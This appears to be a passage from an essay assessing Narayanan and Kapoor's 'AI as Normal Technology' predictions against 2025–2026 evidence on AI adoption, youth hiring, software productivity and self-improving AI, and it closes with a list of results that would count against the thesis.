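Their example of a product that failed for safety reasons is a hospital tool that Epic, a medical software company, made to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In the tests, the tool was therefore partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the illness, but a useful warning has to come before the prescription.

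Self-driving cars show why products can take a long time to develop even when the method works. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Cars also improve with practice, but each version could only drive where it was already fairly safe, so the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to resemble driving in this way. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

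They illustrate the last stage with electricity. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. A steam engine had driven a whole factory through shafts and belts, so owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory in the order of production. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

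The comparison may exaggerate how long AI will take, because an office that already has computers doesn't need a new building. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now give a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, and that this probably speeds up the whole process slightly, but they reply that the other steps remain. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

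The critics found about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and most of these used statistical formulas that are decades old. They took this as a sign that organisations adopt new methods slowly when errors have serious consequences. But they had also argued for years that newer methods predict people's futures hardly any better than simple formulas. If so, organisations had little to gain by switching, and their use of old formulas is weak evidence that they are slow to adopt better methods. Organisations have more reason to adopt generative AI, because it does work.

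### How much of the working week involves AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people measure the spread of AI by counting users instead of hours of use. A survey they cite found that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but workers as a whole used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that an hour with AI is a quarter more productive than one without.

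The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which 20 percent of adults were using after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for longer each day. They think AI may well have spread more slowly if measured by hours of use.

In September 2025 they added that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first one. They also dismissed a popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months as showing curious people trying something new, and noted that ChatGPT's growth had slowed a year later. The slowdown was poor evidence, because growth had picked up again by the time they wrote.

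Counts of companies, like counts of people, don't measure how heavily each one uses AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025, but a firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer to measuring intensity of use in a 2025 study of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time. The economists also checked official records of pay and hours, and ruled out an average effect larger than 1 percent on either.

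All of this data predates the coding agents of 2026. A September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech found much heavier use among 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would mean doing the same work in 33 hours, a productivity gain of about 20 percent. But people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, as METR found with programmers, and two of the organisations behind the survey develop AI.

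The survey's other result fits the normal-technology view well. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. AI had helped them produce ideas faster than they could run the tests.

National productivity figures can't yet settle the question. American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, while companies were learning to use computers and the internet, and at about half that rate over the following 15 years. An AI effect of less than one percentage point would be hard to distinguish from swings of that size. But if every worker saved as much time as the scientists say they save, the effect would be obvious in the figures.

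### Fewer first jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to proceed task by task. When AI makes a task cheap, people move to tasks it cannot do, some of which may not exist yet. They think it implausible that AI would automate a large part of the economy at once, so they do not expect sudden mass unemployment.

In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published a study whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". They reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their first study, a year earlier, had put the relative decline at 13 percent. It used payroll records covering millions of American workers and compared jobs within the same company, so a bad year for one company could not explain the result. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline.

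The Banque de France found a similar pattern in October 2026. Since late 2022, French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total employment in those occupations had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so in Canada, at least, part of the decline must have another cause. One possible cause is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Employers who expect a downturn usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

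AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though by an uncertain amount. This fits the critics' account, since a company loses much of what its staff know when it dismisses them, and can shrink more cheaply by not replacing people who leave. But if the Stanford estimate is even roughly right, AI kept many young people from getting a first job within four years, before most companies had reorganised anything. Narayanan said in his keynote that this reorganisation, the last stage, had "not really gotten started". So AI can noticeably harm one group long before the economy as a whole changes.

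One of Narayanan's two reassuring examples about automation and jobs has so far held up better than the other. In the keynote, he pointed out that cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, so banks employed more tellers. That was true for decades, but the number of tellers has since fallen a long way as customers moved to online banking. His other example was radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet there are now more radiologists, and they use AI enthusiastically.

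Narayanan has been less consistent about translators. The 2025 essay listed them among the few occupations with "substantial job losses", but in the keynote he said their employment had stayed more or less stable. Both could be true, because many translators are freelancers, who can lose most of their income without changing figures that count only employees.

### Software, where change has been fastest

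Narayanan and Kapoor treat software as a test case because programmers adopted agents early and few regulations slow adoption. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, they divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They call this a sandwich and argue that AI has reduced only the work in the middle, execution.

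Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who used agents wrote eight times as many lines of code but released only 30 percent more software. By Amdahl's law, if writing code became eight times faster and output rose by 30 percent, writing code must have been roughly 26 percent of the work. Agents tend to write longer code than necessary, so eight may overstate the speedup, but with a threefold speedup the share would still be only about 35 percent. In the keynote, Narayanan estimated it at perhaps a third. If he is right, even instant coding could raise output by at most half.

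The large software rewrites of 2026, such as the Bun project's move to a new programming language in 11 days, do not contradict this, because copying an existing program leaves far fewer decisions to make.

The sandwich model also explains the layoffs better than the companies' own accounts do. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap's chief executive gave AI as the main reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs in April, after an investor had campaigned for savings. In one survey, 59 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

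New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by all the filings. The filings may understate AI's role, because a company that boasts of AI to investors may not want to blame it for layoffs on a labour department form. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that layoff data would also miss most of AI's effect on jobs if AI mostly reduces hiring.

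In another survey the critics cite, 21 percent of more than 1,000 executives had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had made them because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as proof that executives believe a misleading story. But the cuts still put people out of work, which is a problem for the critics' argument. Beliefs about AI can spread among executives in months, and nothing in the chain of four stages slows them down.

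Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so the real gap may be smaller. If a gap of 3 points a year lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer jobs than without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to increase employment, because cheaper software should lead people to want much more of it, as it has since 1950. They acknowledge that individual careers may still be unstable.

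Software also provides the first evidence for their prediction that people will spend more and more of their working time telling AI what to do and checking the result. The developer Simon Willison says that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. In recorded sessions from programmers who volunteered their data, only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the programmers' saved work. Code that people accepted without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by humans. The volunteers may not be typical, but these results suggest that careful supervision has commercial value.

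Anthropic's revenue is the hardest figure to reconcile with slow diffusion. According to Fortune, the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Revenue reflects how heavily customers use AI better than user counts do, because many business customers pay per token. At an annual rate of $68 billion, Anthropic's revenue is still well under a tenth of one percent of world output, and much of it probably comes from software. Quarterly growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. But if revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter for two more years, it would reach an annual rate of about $1.5 trillion, and customers would be unlikely to pay that much for a technology they had not yet worked out how to use.

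### The predictions after 20 months

| Call | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| AI's transformative economic effects will take decades (April 2025). | Open |
| AI will spread slowly where errors are costly (April 2025). | Partly held |
| AI will not suddenly automate a large part of the economy (April 2025). | Open |
| A growing share of human work will be specifying and controlling AI (April 2025). | Held in software, open elsewhere |
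| The world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025 (September 2025). | Open |
| AI has not replaced software engineers (June 2026). | Held |
| AI will not replace software engineers (June 2026). | Open |

The second prediction has held up better for professionals than for the public. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. But many American adults now ask chatbots for medical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the essay that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation, but patients' use of chatbots seems to be an example of it. Patients can ask a chatbot questions at home without anyone's approval, while laws and professional codes slow adoption in hospitals.

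In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues suggested that products might need a decade or more to make full use of existing AI. That prediction may never get a clean test, because newer models keep replacing the ones they had in mind.

### If AI speeds up its own development

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to the essay, argues that a loop of self-improvement will probably begin within 2 to 10 years. The group expects this loop to produce models so capable that any list of things AI cannot do will be irrelevant.

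Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles to AI's spread are mostly outside the computer. A superintelligent AI might propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on thousands of patients, which can take 10 to 15 years. They also expect a system confined to a laboratory to improve slowly at most real jobs, because it has to learn those jobs by doing them.

Progress in mathematics weakens this answer a little. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI can get very far without learning on the job in a field where software can check the answers. But proving a theorem doesn't require patients, customers or permits, so this example doesn't affect the argument about medicine.

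Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, put the disagreement most clearly in an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan was thinking about when AI would have changed nearly every job, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and courts, while Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear. She thought AI companies might use their best systems mainly for AI research, so that everyone else would see little until very late. She also pointed out that regulations and customers' caution do little to slow harmful uses.

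Both views could be right. Schools and insurers could take 20 years to reorganise while a few companies, or criminals, did something drastic with AI in two. The normal-technology argument is much stronger for the average workplace than for the most reckless one. New companies may also speed up adoption, because a firm built around AI from the start has no old habits to change and can take customers from firms that do.

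### A name that needs explaining

Many readers find "normal" a strange word for what Narayanan expects. He told Cotra that we are "definitely headed" for a world in which companies must let AI make most of their decisions to compete, though he thought this would take decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor do not mean to understate AI's impact, but argues that their reasoning does so anyway, because AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

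In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that by "normal" they mean we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies can be sorted into normal and abnormal ones. The explanation is clear enough, but they have to repeat it to nearly every audience, and a reader who knows only the title will expect much less change than they do. The theory could still be right even though the label works badly.

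In November 2026, a scholar of technology studies defended the word "normal" in How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. He argues that people have taken up generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary, even boring way. A few enthusiasts show what it can do, others try it, and they keep using it only if it helps. He adds that people experience a tool differently when their managers force it on them. A data scientist at Block, who turned down a 75 percent raise and left, complained that the company had "shoved AI down everyone’s throats" with very limited gains in productivity.

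Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to the word "normal" for almost the opposite reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that calling AI normal presents it as the next step in unstoppable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in the United States after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers who present themselves as neutral servants of progress shield their work from political scrutiny. Watters thinks that people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both wrongly tell the public it has no choice.

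Early in their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future. In the keynote, Narayanan urged AI researchers to set clear limits on what they hand over to AI, and called a future in which AI owns companies dystopian even if the AI behaves well. So accusing them of telling people to surrender would be unfair.

But Watters has identified a real gap, because when the critics discuss choices, they mostly mean how to adopt AI and seldom whether to. In their slides, they advise governments to "promote diffusion", and in the November 2026 essay on the missing quadrant, Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who protect existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. A teacher who wants no AI in the classroom will find little support there. Evidence about how fast AI spreads can't settle this disagreement, because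 Watters is asking who gets to decide.

### Did they change their minds or their claim?

In December 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, and early in 2023 Narayanan ranked language models below the internet and the smartphone. In 2025 they compared AI to electricity. For a May 2026 seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Narayanan wrote that the possibility of AI automating most cognitive labour "is worth taking seriously". Two months later, he said in a keynote that he and Kapoor were not AI sceptics.

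That last statement is fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor always thought language models were useful. But they have clearly raised their estimate of how much change AI will bring, and they were right to, though they seldom mention it. On a page that lists their main essays, they explain the newsletter's new name as a move from calling out harmful products to looking further ahead, which is a change of subject rather than of opinion. They have been more open about a smaller mistake. In the guide, they wrote that they had been wrong to think people felt overwhelmed by AI only because every generation exaggerates the change it is living through. In the past, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to a technology, but now people have to decide about each new AI tool as soon as they hear of it.

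The critics' original essay compared AI to electricity in its second sentence, so some readers are wrong to suspect that the critics stretched the word "normal" once AI turned out to be more powerful than they had expected. The missing-quadrant essay doesn't redefine the claim either. It charts views of AI by how seriously they take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles, and recommends taking both seriously. Their emphasis has shifted, though. In 2025 the critics treated slow institutions mainly as a reason to stay calm. In the newer essay, they also want to speed some of them up, for instance by testing drugs partly in computer simulations.

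On self-improving AI, however, Narayanan and Kapoor have narrowed their claim. In the 2025 essay, they wrote that their argument about slow effects would apply even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". That September, they still denied that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved self-improving AI. By July 2026, Narayanan explicitly made an exception for a discontinuity of this kind.

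Part of this is honest uncertainty that was there from the start. Narayanan told Cotra in 2025 that he would change many of his views if AI companies began to trust their own systems with broad responsibilities, such as leading teams and moving large sums of money. But this exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, which holds that hospitals and courts slow AI down. On that account, a better model should make little difference, however its makers built it. If a much better model could get around these institutions, capability matters more than the theory allows. In the same keynote, Narayanan said that nothing an AI company does in a laboratory will put everyone out of work, which leaves very little for the exception to cover.

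### Results that would count against them

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds about the theory. This follows from the theory itself, which is about how quickly AI capabilities lead to effects. But it rules out most AI news as evidence, and they expect those effects to take decades. They also called the thesis a "very weak claim" that strikes many readers as almost true by definition. The general advice to compare AI with earlier technologies may be that weak, but the prediction that transformation will take decades is not. They accepted that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

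In 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would reconsider his view if, by the end of 2026, a fairly general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that people wanted to use it. He said that would be a "big shift". Agents can now do much of this, but in his July 2026 keynote Narayanan still thought that an agent could have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. By that standard, the assistant does not yet exist, though he and Cotra never agreed on how well it would have to work.

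Some results would be easier to measure:

- American output per hour grows by 5 percent a year for several years, well above the rate during the spread of computers and the internet, and studies trace most of the increase to AI.
- Companies in many industries start dismissing experienced workers because AI has taken over their tasks, and those workers do not find similar jobs.
- Software teams release two or three times as much as before without hiring more engineers, which could not happen if writing code were only a third of the work.
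- Hospitals, banks and courts let AI make important decisions without human review within a year or two of a model's release.

A single good year for productivity would not disprove the prediction. Nor would rapid change in one industry, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect some jobs to go much sooner than others. The test is also harder to judge if governments follow their advice and remove many of the obstacles, because AI might then spread faster than they predicted. But if it spread faster because AI had learned to improve itself, they should still count the prediction as failed, because they argued in the original essay that faster progress in the laboratory would not be enough to cause this.
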